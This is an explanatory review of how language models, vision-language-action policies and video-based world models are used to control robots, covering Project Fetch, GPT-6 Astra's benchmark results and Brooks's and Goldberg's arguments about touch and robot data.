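The experiment in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was closer to ordinary programming. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.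 The difference in time is a rough estimate because the experiment compared only two teams, and the team without Claude had lost a tool its members used every day. Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in the experiment, couldn't do the tasks by itself because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model connected to the robot's camera and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It then wrote two programs, one for steering the robot by hand and one for tracking its position. These four tasks took it 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. Opus 4.7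 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and lined it up, but it controlled the pushes poorly. A person with a hand controller sees the ball roll off course and adjusts the next push, but Opus 4.7 struggled to write a program that did the same. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one, so the robot was capable of fetching.

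Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they credit general scaling. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that broad training helps with robot software, but much weaker evidence that it helps with control, since none of the four tasks required the model to work out how the legs should move.

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) applied an unmodified agent framework, which Anthropic had built around Claude, to simulated manipulation tasks, including LIBERO. The agent received information about the scene that a camera wouldn't supply, which made objects much easier to locate. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several language models on a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real robot dog, among other bodies, with commands at various levels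 of detail. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models in that study made increasing progress through the stages of LIBERO's tasks but finished at most 5.5% of the tasks. Specialised VLAs score above 98% on LIBERO, so two months before Astra's release a general-purpose model looked like a poor choice for steering an arm.

### How direct control works

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks several groups had used it to move robot arms under direct control. This means that a general-purpose model chooses every motion target, with no learned robot policy between it and the arm. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) distinguishes direct control from hybrid control, in which the model works with a learned policy or body controller. Zhang and colleagues also exclude models fine-tuned for the robot or the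 task from direct control, since fine-tuning would make them vision-language-action models (VLAs).

A trial starts with a written description of the robot. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, this covers the directions of the axes, the height of the table, the reach of the arms and the meaning of the gripper values. It also includes general advice, such as using the wrist camera on an idle arm to inspect the work area. The model then receives the instruction, the camera images and each gripper's current pose in numbers. It answers with a tool call, a piece of structured text that other software can execute.

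In Zhou and colleagues' interface, where a call gives a shift Δ*p*, a rotation Δ*q* and a gripper value, the software adds the shift to the measured position *p* and applies the rotation to the measured orientation *q*:

*p*<sub>target</sub> = *p* + Δ*p*

*q*<sub>target</sub> = Δ*q* ⊗ *q*

The rotation is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes an axis and an angle, and ⊗ combines two of them. A turn by an angle *θ* around the vertical axis is (cos(*θ*/2), 0, 0, sin(*θ*/2)), so a quarter turn is roughly (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707). The model has to produce these numbers itself from the images.

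Ordinary software with no learned components then uses inverse kinematics to find suitable joint angles, checks them against the joint limits and moves the arm in small increments. When a robot has two arms, Zhou and colleagues' software rejects the step for both if the command for either is invalid. The model uses the new images and the reported pose error to choose its next call, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the trial reaches its step limit.

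Suppose the gripper is 29 cm from a cup, straight ahead, and each call can move it by at most 10 cm. The model then needs at least three calls to reach the cup. It might move the gripper 10 cm forward, check the new images and move it another 10 cm. If the images now show the gripper 1 cm too far to the left, the third call can move it 9 cm forward and 1 cm to the right, a distance of about 9.1 cm, which is within the limit. A fourth call closes the fingers and a fifth lifts the cup. If the fingers close on nothing, the next images should show this, and the model can open them and try again.

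The size of the movements is a design choice. Zhang and colleagues' tool takes absolute targets instead of shifts, for example a height of 0.9 metres for the left gripper, so one call could cover all 29 cm. Larger movements take fewer calls, but the model gets no new images until the gripper arrives, and the gripper may have knocked the cup over by then. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made functions for picking up and placing objects because these would have solved part of the task for the model. Every call includes a short note on what the model sees and why it is making the movement. The software keeps these notes in the model's input for the rest of the trial but keeps only the images from the last two turns.

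To test whether Astra uses the feedback, Zhang and colleagues repeated eight pick-up trials that it had completed without trouble, this time interfering with its movements. When they displaced every movement at random, by 10 cm on average, Astra still picked up the object in three of the eight trials. When they reversed the directions of the axes without explaining the change, it succeeded in four. In one of those four, it wrote that it had been confusing forward with backward. A controller that ignored feedback would rarely grasp anything with errors of 10 cm, so the feedback loop seems to correct mistakes. But eight trials per condition are very few, and some of the successes may have come from repeated attempts rather than a better understanding of what had gone wrong.

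### Astra's scores

In the largest test of direct control, Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks. They gave it 50 trials per task, or 2,100 in total, with no demonstrations and a limit of 100 calls per trial. Astra succeeded in 472 trials (22.48%), compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best public policy. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate runs from about 20.7% to 24.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Both controllers still failed about four times out of five. Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding the instruction or coping with a new scene, while DM0.5 did better where precision or long sequences mattered.

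Even so, the result surprised many people in the field, because Astra had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. Developers normally fine-tune a policy this way before they submit it, and they had done so for the version of π0.5 released for RoboDojo. Zhou and colleagues, who tested Astra on RoboDojo with their own interface, measured a similar success rate of 26.92%.

The Galbot Team, from a robot manufacturer, reports a far higher success rate on RoboLab. The team chose ten of its tasks, most of which involved putting named objects in named places with a single arm. The others involved stacking objects and turning a mug upright. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, five per task. π0.5 and another robot policy each succeeded in 18, and a third in 17. None of these controllers had trained on demonstrations of the tasks. The confidence interval for Astra's success rate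 runs from about 90% to nearly 100%, so it was clearly better than π0.5 on these tasks.

Astra might not do as well on RoboLab's other 110 tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by the Joint Research Team, also covers RoboLab and describes Astra's success there as only moderate, so the Galbot Team's ten tasks were probably easier for Astra than the benchmark as a whole. The Galbot Team also tested direct control on ten RoboDojo tasks, picked mainly from those where π0.5 does badly, and it succeeded in 13 of 50 trials.

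Astra's best result on a complete benchmark comes from RoboMME, which has 16 simulated tasks that require memory. In one of them, the robot watches containers cover several coloured cubes and must later lift the container that hides the green one. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of the benchmark's 800 test trials, or 92.1%. The model's input kept the entire trial, with a camera frame for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. The best entry on the public leaderboard, a policy trained on 1,587 RoboMME demonstrations, had reached 60.8%, and its developers reported 75.5% with about nine times as much data.

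Astra's 92.1% is higher than the 90.5% people had scored on the same benchmark, but the human players only selected skills and objects, and a planner with access to the simulator's data carried out the movements, so the scores don't show that Astra is better than a person at such tasks. Jedlicki and colleagues also developed their set-up partly on the test trials and ran the final version only once, so 92.1% may be somewhat too high. On the other hand, 23 of the 63 failures came from a task in which Astra signalled that it had finished pushing a cube while its gripper was still closed, and the benchmark counts a push only if the gripper is open at the end.

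In Zhang and colleagues' test, Astra succeeded in only 38.7% of RoboDojo's memory trials. This test used different tasks from Jedlicki and colleagues' and gave the model less history, keeping images from only the last two turns rather than the whole trial. A low score under direct control may therefore reflect the interface as well as the model. All of these tests also took place in simulators that pause while the model computes, whereas real objects can keep moving. In Zhou and colleagues' zero-shot trials on real hardware, Astra succeeded 40% of the time.

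### Ten times the steps

The Joint Research Team reports that Astra succeeded in 81.9% of its RoboDojo trials, more than three times the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. Both teams tested the same model, but under such different conditions that the two rates can't be compared directly.

One difference is preparation. Before the trials, the Joint Research Team let Astra study the training demonstrations for each task and write what they call a knowledge package. A typical package contains written advice, numerical examples of movements, pictures of important moments, tests for whether a step has worked, and short Python programs that calculate movements. The team then froze the package and supplied it in every trial of that task, without changing the model's weights. The preparation did not use the test trials. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' 22.48% is a zero-shot result, for which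 Astra had a description of each task but no examples of anyone doing it.

The other difference is that RoboDojo ends a trial after a fixed number of steps, while the Joint Research Team allowed up to ten times as many. They didn't reset the scene during a trial, so Astra had to continue from whatever state its mistakes had left. They write that the extra steps roughly tripled the success rate, which implies that it was about 27% at the standard limit, even with the knowledge packages. Most of the gap between 22.48% and 81.9% therefore comes from the extra steps.

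More attempts would raise almost any controller's score. If a controller succeeds in 27% of attempts and can make ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.73<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.96.

Astra's attempts weren't independent, because it might have pushed the object out of reach or misread the scene the same way each time, so it scored 81.9% rather than 96%. The Joint Research Team take the improvement as evidence that Astra can detect a failed action, change its strategy and recover. This is reasonable, because a block that has fallen over is often harder to pick up than one in its starting position, and a policy that had learned only from clean demonstrations might keep repeating the same mistake. But the other policies' published scores are for the standard step limit, so nobody can tell how much of the gain is special to Astra until somebody also gives DM0.5 ten times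 the steps.

Unlike the standard limit, the longer step limit tests whether the model can eventually find a way to do the task in a simulator where mistakes have no consequences. A person who wants the dishes done also cares how long it takes and what breaks. The Joint Research Team concludes from its trials on real robots that safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time make it hard to raise the success rate there by allowing more steps.

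### Whether broad training explains the results

In the RoboDojo test, Astra received written information that the public policies lacked. Zhang and colleagues added text from the benchmark's wiki to each instruction to describe the task and the stages that earn points. The text for a simple pick-up task includes the requirement to lift the right object by at least 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues took the public policies' scores from the leaderboard and did not rerun those policies with the added text. The text could matter a good deal in a task with unusual rules, although demonstrations of the task give a policy trained on them much of the same information in another form.

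The text can't explain Astra's success by itself, because two other language models received it and still failed. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.88% over the same 2,100 trials with the same tools, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92% over 420 trials. The conversion software can't have been doing the hard part either, since it was identical for all three models. Astra's ability to steer the arms must have come largely from the model itself.

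The model's ability to steer a robot could have come from robot data. In these studies, "zero-shot" means that the researchers did not train the model for the tasks, but OpenAI could have trained it on robot data earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as the kinds of data used, leaves the box for other kinds empty, and does not mention robots. But a recording of a robot consists mainly of video and numbers, and a company can store the numbers as text, so robot data could fall under the listed kinds. OpenAI also used private datasets from third parties, synthetic data and material that its vendors created for a wide variety of tasks, all of which it describes only in general terms. The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets".

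The public documents don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on a large collection of robot movements. If it did, Astra's results would support the people who build VLAs, who have always said that language models need such training. If it did not, the results would show that a model can learn to place a gripper from pictures, text and other work on a computer, and the case for broad training would be very strong.

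Astra could have learned something useful for controlling robots from using computers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, but not robotics, among the fields in which the company calls the model state of the art. A model that operates a computer looks at a screenshot, chooses a point, clicks on it and looks at the result. This is much the same loop as direct control of a robot, but in two dimensions and without physical objects. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at locating things in an image might well carry over to a robot's camera, but this is a guess, and none of the robot studies tested it.

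The large difference between the models also limits what anyone can conclude about language models in general. Zhang and colleagues say so and treat Astra as a case study. Supporters of broad training can answer that GPT-5.5 was less capable and that other models will catch up, much as Claude went from getting stuck connecting to the robot dog to finishing in minutes what had taken people hours. This is possible, but the increase from 0.88% to 22.48% is so large that something more specific than general ability may have changed between the two models.

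A fairly simple experiment would help to settle whether broad training explains Astra's ability to steer the arms. It would test GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Both models score about as high as Astra or higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a number of general tests. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. If both could steer the arms about as well as Astra with the same tools, broad training would be the likely explanation. If they did no better than GPT-5.5, the cause would probably be something particular to how OpenAI trained Astra.

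## The view that robots need models that predict the physical world

Some researchers think a language model is the wrong starting point for controlling a robot. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company released V-JEPA 2, discussed below. He has argued for years that text is a poor basis for understanding the physical world. The sentence "the cup fell over", for example, doesn't describe how the cup tipped or how hard it was pushed. In 2022 he proposed that machines should instead learn to understand the world and act in it largely by observation. For a robot, this would mean that a network, called a world model, learns from video how scenes change, and the robot chooses movements by the results the network predicts.

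Predictive models are appealing partly because they can learn from video, which is plentiful. Most video has no record of motor commands, but a network can still learn from it that unsupported cups fall. Engineers then need robot recordings only to teach the network what the robot's own movements do.

Robots can turn predictions into movements in two main ways. A planner tries many possible movements in the world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. A world action model (WAM) generates a predicted future together with the movements that lead to it.

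### Planning with V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a planner that Meta released in June 2025. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network's encoder turns video into a representation, a large set of numbers that describes what the video shows. During training, the software hid parts of each clip, and the network's predictor learned to infer the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones.

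Most video models predict pixels, so they have to predict details that nobody could foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A representation can leave those details out and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. However, the encoder could learn to give every video the same representation, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, the researchers took the correct answers for training from a second copy of the encoder, which changes only slowly as a running average of the first.

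The network could not yet predict the effects of a robot's commands. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video from a common type of robot arm. Given the current image, the gripper's pose and a movement, the predictor learned to predict the encoder's representation of the image a quarter of a second later. The recordings included failed attempts, and nobody had to label the tasks or mark which attempts succeeded. A predictor can learn from a clumsy movement because the video still shows the movement's effects, whereas imitation learning would copy it.

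To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the goal, for example the cup on its shelf. The encoder turns this picture into a representation *z*<sub>g</sub>. For a candidate sequence of movements *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>, the predictor *P* starts from the present representation *z* and gripper pose *s* and computes how the scene would end up. The candidate's score is its distance from the goal:

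*E*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>) = ‖*P*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>T</sub>; *s*, *z*) − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>

The bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. A real representation has about 360,000 numbers, but suppose it had three and the goal was (5, 2, 0). A candidate with predicted result (4, 2, 1) would score 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and one with predicted result (1, 2, 0) would score 4, so the planner would choose the first.

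The planner can't try every possible sequence of movements, so it draws some at random, keeps the ones with the lowest scores, draws new ones close to those, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, and then the planner starts again from a new image. This makes the planner fairly tolerant of errors. In one example, the correct movement was 10 cm to the side, but the score was lowest at about 5 cm. The direction was right, and the arm could cover the remaining distance in later steps.

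Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA from 2024, which they had fine-tuned on the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
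| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 80% success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The arm also succeeded at picking up and placing the box much more often than when the task was only to grasp it, which is puzzling. The lead over Octo is still too large to be due to chance, but Octo is considerably older than π0.5, so the comparison doesn't show how the planner would do against current VLAs.

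The researchers also gave the planner a good deal of help. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For pick-and-place, they supplied three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. In at least one of the laboratories, the planner planned only one movement ahead, so the people who chose the pictures had done most of the long-range planning.

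Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. If half of the possible movements at each step keep a plan on track, a random sequence of 20 movements stays on track about once in a million tries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World-Value-Action Model*, prove a general version of this result for uniform random search. They propose drawing candidate plans from a network trained to generate realistic futures, so that most candidates are at least feasible. The V-JEPA 2 planner does better than random search by refining its candidate plans over several rounds, but Assran and colleagues acknowledge that long plans remain a problem.

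The V-JEPA 2 experiments support predicting representations instead of pixels. With Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, as the world model, each movement took four minutes to compute, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place trial. The V-JEPA 2 planner needed 16 seconds per movement on the same graphics card, although it tested ten times as many candidate actions. Cosmos might have done better with more candidates, but each pick-and-place trial already took over an hour. Even with V-JEPA 2, the 18 movements in a trial require almost five minutes of computing.

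### Generating the video and the movements together

World action models avoid this search. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced DreamZero, which NVIDIA built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They argue that a vision-language model, trained mostly on still pictures with text, can identify what a robot should do but contains little information about how to do it. A VLA can move a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned to recognize her face from web data and to move cans from robot data, but it can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data covers that skill. A video generator is trained on videos of many things being untied, folded and poured, and it had to learn how they move to predict the next frames.

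DreamZero receives recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction. It generates 1.6 seconds of video and the matching 48 movements at the same time by flow matching, which π0 uses for movements alone. If *o* stands for what the robot has sensed so far, *ℓ* for the instruction, *v* for the future video and *a* for the movements, the joint prediction can be split into two factors:

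p(*v*, *a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = p(*v* | *o*, *ℓ*) × p(*a* | *o*, *v*)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which the generator could already do. The second, called inverse dynamics, predicts which movements would produce a given video, such as one of the gripper closing around a cup. This factor omits the instruction because the video already shows what should happen. Ye and colleagues train one network for both factors so that the video and the movements stay consistent. After the robot moves, new camera images replace the predicted ones, which keeps errors in the video from building up.

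DreamZero trained on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings and tested all the models in new places with new objects. On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero's average progress was 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and taking a hat off a mannequin, it was 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

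These figures give partial credit, but Ye and colleagues also report success rates for a single-armed robot on tasks whose verbs were missing from its training data. DreamZero succeeded in 22.5% of trials, GR00T in 12.5% and π0.5 in 7.5%. Each model had only 40 trials, so these rates represent nine, five and three successes, and chance could explain much of the difference. DreamZero's advantage also shrank when the models were trained on many hours of demonstrations of the task being tested. It was then clearly ahead in packing fruit but about level in folding shirts and clearing a table.

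A smaller experiment suggests that the lead doesn't come from size alone. After shorter training on the varied recordings, DreamZero reached 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks. VLAs of similar size, which had no earlier robot training, reached 0%. They often hovered near the objects without touching them.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a simpler way to turn a video generator into a robot policy. Video generators compress images into a sequence of blocks of numbers called latent frames. The researchers inserted extra blocks into this sequence and filled them with copies of the robot's joint positions, its next movements and an estimate of how likely the attempt was to succeed. The generator then learned to produce these blocks the same way it produces images, without any new components.

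Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, about as often as the leading VLAs. Its result on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, is more informative because it scored 67.1% with 50 demonstrations per task, while the next best policies scored 66.4% with 300. On a real two-armed robot, it completed an average of 93.6% of the work across four tasks, more than π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT+ did after fine-tuning on the same 185 demonstrations. The VLAs had the most trouble collecting scattered candies and opening a sealable bag, which requires millimetre precision.

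To test whether knowledge from video was responsible, the researchers also trained the same network from scratch. Its score for folding shirts fell by 18.7 points, and its movements were so jerky that the researchers stopped the test to protect the robot. On LIBERO, its score fell by only 3.9 points.

### Where the two camps overlap

DreamZero and Cosmos Policy differ from LeCun's proposal more than their use of video suggests. Both generate images, which he wanted to avoid, and DreamZero produces one future instead of comparing several. Both models, like Li and colleagues' model, also take instructions as text through a language encoder trained by others. The V-JEPA 2 planner doesn't use language, but it needs a picture of the goal. Pictures are awkward for requests such as asking for a cup of tea, and Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such planners to language models.

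VLAs have moved toward prediction, since π0.7 can use generated pictures of the near future in its prompt. Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI trained it on video as well as text. Its results count against the claim that a language model can't control an arm, but they don't show that text is enough. WAMs, like VLAs, depend on robot recordings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *World Action Agent*, and the 500 hours of recordings used for DreamZero support it. DreamZero does seem to adapt quickly, though. After 30 minutes of recordings from another two-armed robot with similar grippers, it could move objects that were not in those recordings.

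The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a network should learn before it sees any robot data.

### Whether the predictions are worth their cost

Generating video is slow. In its basic form, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly by removing the noise in fewer steps. They also let the robot carry out one chunk of movement while the model computes the next. This is fast enough for many household tasks, but it requires two of NVIDIA's expensive data-centre processors, while VLAs can run faster on a consumer graphics card.

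Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in its predicted video, which the robot then carried out. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging because better video generators should make better robots. Their version with 5 billion parameters generated more impossible scenes than the one with 14 billion and made less than half as much progress on its tasks.

Cosmos Policy had a related problem when the researchers used it for planning, which involves proposing several chunks of movement, predicting the result of each and choosing the most promising. Because it had learned only from successful demonstrations, it sometimes failed to predict that the bag's slider would slip out of the gripper. The researchers then trained it on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, and planning raised its score on the two hardest tasks by 12.5 points. But each chunk took about five seconds to compute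 and covered only two seconds of movement, so the robot spent most of its time waiting.

A more basic doubt is whether a robot needs to predict the future while it works. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict video during training but skips this step at run time. It performed about as well as leading methods in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that most of the benefit of video prediction comes from training. DreamZero's fastest version, which computes its movements while the video is still mostly noise, provides similar evidence. It made 74% progress in clearing a table, compared with 83% for the version that refined the video in four steps.

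*iWAM* (2026) compares Fast-WAM, which acts without first predicting the future, with a model that generates the future before acting. Fast-WAM did as well when the tests resembled the training data, but it fell well behind on new tasks and in new environments. If that holds up, skipping the prediction does the most harm in unfamiliar situations, where world models are supposed to help most. As a compromise, the researchers train a network to supply, in a single pass, only the information about the future that the movement requires.

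Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* They added prediction to the same VLA in four ways and measured its success rate on LIBERO-Plus, which varies features of LIBERO's scenes such as camera position and lighting. The VLA scored 71.8% without prediction and 74.1% when it used prediction only in training. The best version that kept a predictor running after training scored 76.2%, so training alone provided about half of the gain. Fast-WAM scored only 49.1% on this test. Skipping prediction can't be the whole reason, since the VLA with no prediction did much better.

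The value of a prediction may also depend on the stage of the task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five long tasks on a real robot, including passing a plate from one hand to the other. They compared a WAM with a version whose movements couldn't draw on the predicted future. A larger share of that version's failures came while the robot was looking for or approaching an object, while a larger share of the full WAM's failures came during grasping and placing. These are shares of failures, so they don't show that prediction is useless once the robot touches something. In a second experiment, the researchers disturbed different parts of the prediction and found that the near future mattered most during contact, while the more distant future mattered most on the way to the object. For a robot picking up a cup, this would mean that predicted video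 helps more with reaching the cup than with judging how firmly to grip it, since a camera shows very little of the force between a finger and a cup.

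## The view that dexterity needs touch and engineering

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks manual skill depends on forces that cameras miss. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, will not learn to use their hands from videos of people at work. A month earlier, Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley had argued in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, that robots have far too little data to learn from, so engineers should first make them useful with older methods. Both men have a commercial stake. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sorts parcels using the kind of engineering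 he recommends.

### Why Brooks thinks video is not enough

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the shape of an edge, and others detect the faint vibration when an object starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

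The videos show that a skilled person becomes clumsy when she loses touch. But as one reader objected under the essay, a machine that never had touch might not be as clumsy, since it could learn to rely on other signals. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her movements are very different from other people's and would not be good enough for factory work or nursing. He added that nobody without touch can reach into a bag they can't see into, recognise the objects and pull out the right one.

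The recordings that robots learn from contain almost none of this information. Figure and Tesla, two companies that build humanoids, had announced they would train their robots on videos of people doing ordinary tasks. Teleoperation isn't much better. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the operator usually gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, can't feel what its fingers touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that such robots are accurate to within 1 to 3 cm. This is enough to fold a towel, because folding cloth takes little force and a camera can show whether the gripper is holding it.

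One reply is that large networks have overcome similar objections before. Many people thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too, but he argues that in each of the great successes engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition systems split sound into frequency bands, using what telephone engineers had learned about which parts of a signal a listener needs. Image networks detect the same patterns anywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay what a hand feels, so nobody knows what touch data a network should receive.

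The argument rests on three examples, which can't rule out that a network could learn dexterity from cruder data. Brooks's claim is also narrower than his essay's title suggests. In his replies to readers, he says he objects to learning from ordinary colour cameras alone, not to approaches that add other sensors.

### How Goldberg gets to 100,000 years

According to Goldberg's editorial, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that a large vision-language model learns from, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings.

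He doesn't print the conversion, but it is easy to reconstruct for text. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. If the reader never stops to eat or sleep, one year of reading covers

300 × 1.3 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 205 million tokens.

At that speed, 100,000 years of reading is about 20 trillion tokens. Leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, so Goldberg's figure is at the low end. Reading 100 trillion tokens would take about 490,000 years, and a person reading only eight hours a day would need three times as long in each case.

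π0 was trained on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data, a little more than a year (8,760 hours). Datasets have grown since then. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Scale AI, a data company, collected more than 100,000 hours, or over 11 years, in 2025 alone.

The editorial then turns the gap into a waiting time, saying that at current rates a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This assumes that robots will go on recording only one year of data per year. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says that eight hours of teleoperation produce just eight hours of data. That is true of one robot, but many can record at once. If *N* robots each record for a fraction *f* of the day, the wait in years is

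100,000 / (*N* × *f*).

With 1,000 robots working eight hours a day, it is 300 years. With 100,000 robots, it is three.

The comparison also assumes that a second of robot data equals a second of reading, or 6.5 tokens, and this assumption affects the result more than any other. A vision-language model typically turns one image into hundreds of tokens. If a robot records ten images a second and each counts as 200 tokens, a second of recording equals 2,000 tokens, and the gap shrinks from 100,000 to about 325. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, compares robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and puts the gap at a factor of 10 to 100. Wing VC, an investment firm, objects that most robot images add very little, since 30 pictures of a gripper slowly approaching a cup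 contain less information than 30 tokens of text. Both ways of counting are defensible, and experiments will have to show how much a robot can learn from each second and whether it needs as much data as a language model.

### Replies to the data gap

Goldberg had made the same argument in talks before the editorial appeared, and one of those talks prompted a reply, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumes that each second of robot data yields 10 useful tokens. At that rate, one robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and dull recordings, the reply raises this to 70,000 years. It then divides by 1,000 for the number of robots, by 10 for simulated data and by another 10 for videos of people, which leaves 0.7 years. The project would cost about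 a billion dollars.

The two factors of 10 are the weak part, and without them the project would take 70 years. Even according to the reply, they may not multiply, and contact between a gripper and its surroundings may be the hard part, which only real robots can supply data on. Goldberg thinks this is the case. He writes that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but that in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

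In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg gives a simple example of the trouble with contact. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away from the finger. The direction depends on microscopic details of the surfaces underneath, which no camera can see, so he thinks no model could predict the motion exactly. People can still pick up the pencil by putting their fingers around it so that it can't escape, and then closing them. A robot can do the same, which is a good argument for engineering, since a well-chosen grasp makes the exact prediction unnecessary.

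Goldberg calls his proposal "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers build the robot's software from separate parts based on geometry and physics, such as inverse kinematics and motion planning, and use learned networks where they help. They can test and replace each part without changing the rest. The robot becomes reliable enough for someone to buy, and it records data while it works. Ambi's machines, which still drop a parcel a few times an hour, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is far more than the largest teleoperated dataset, but all of it is about parcels, and at that rate 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years to collect. The plan depends on working robots spreading to many more kinds of job. Goldberg expects them to move from each skill to similar ones, as Ambi's did from sorting parcels to stacking them.

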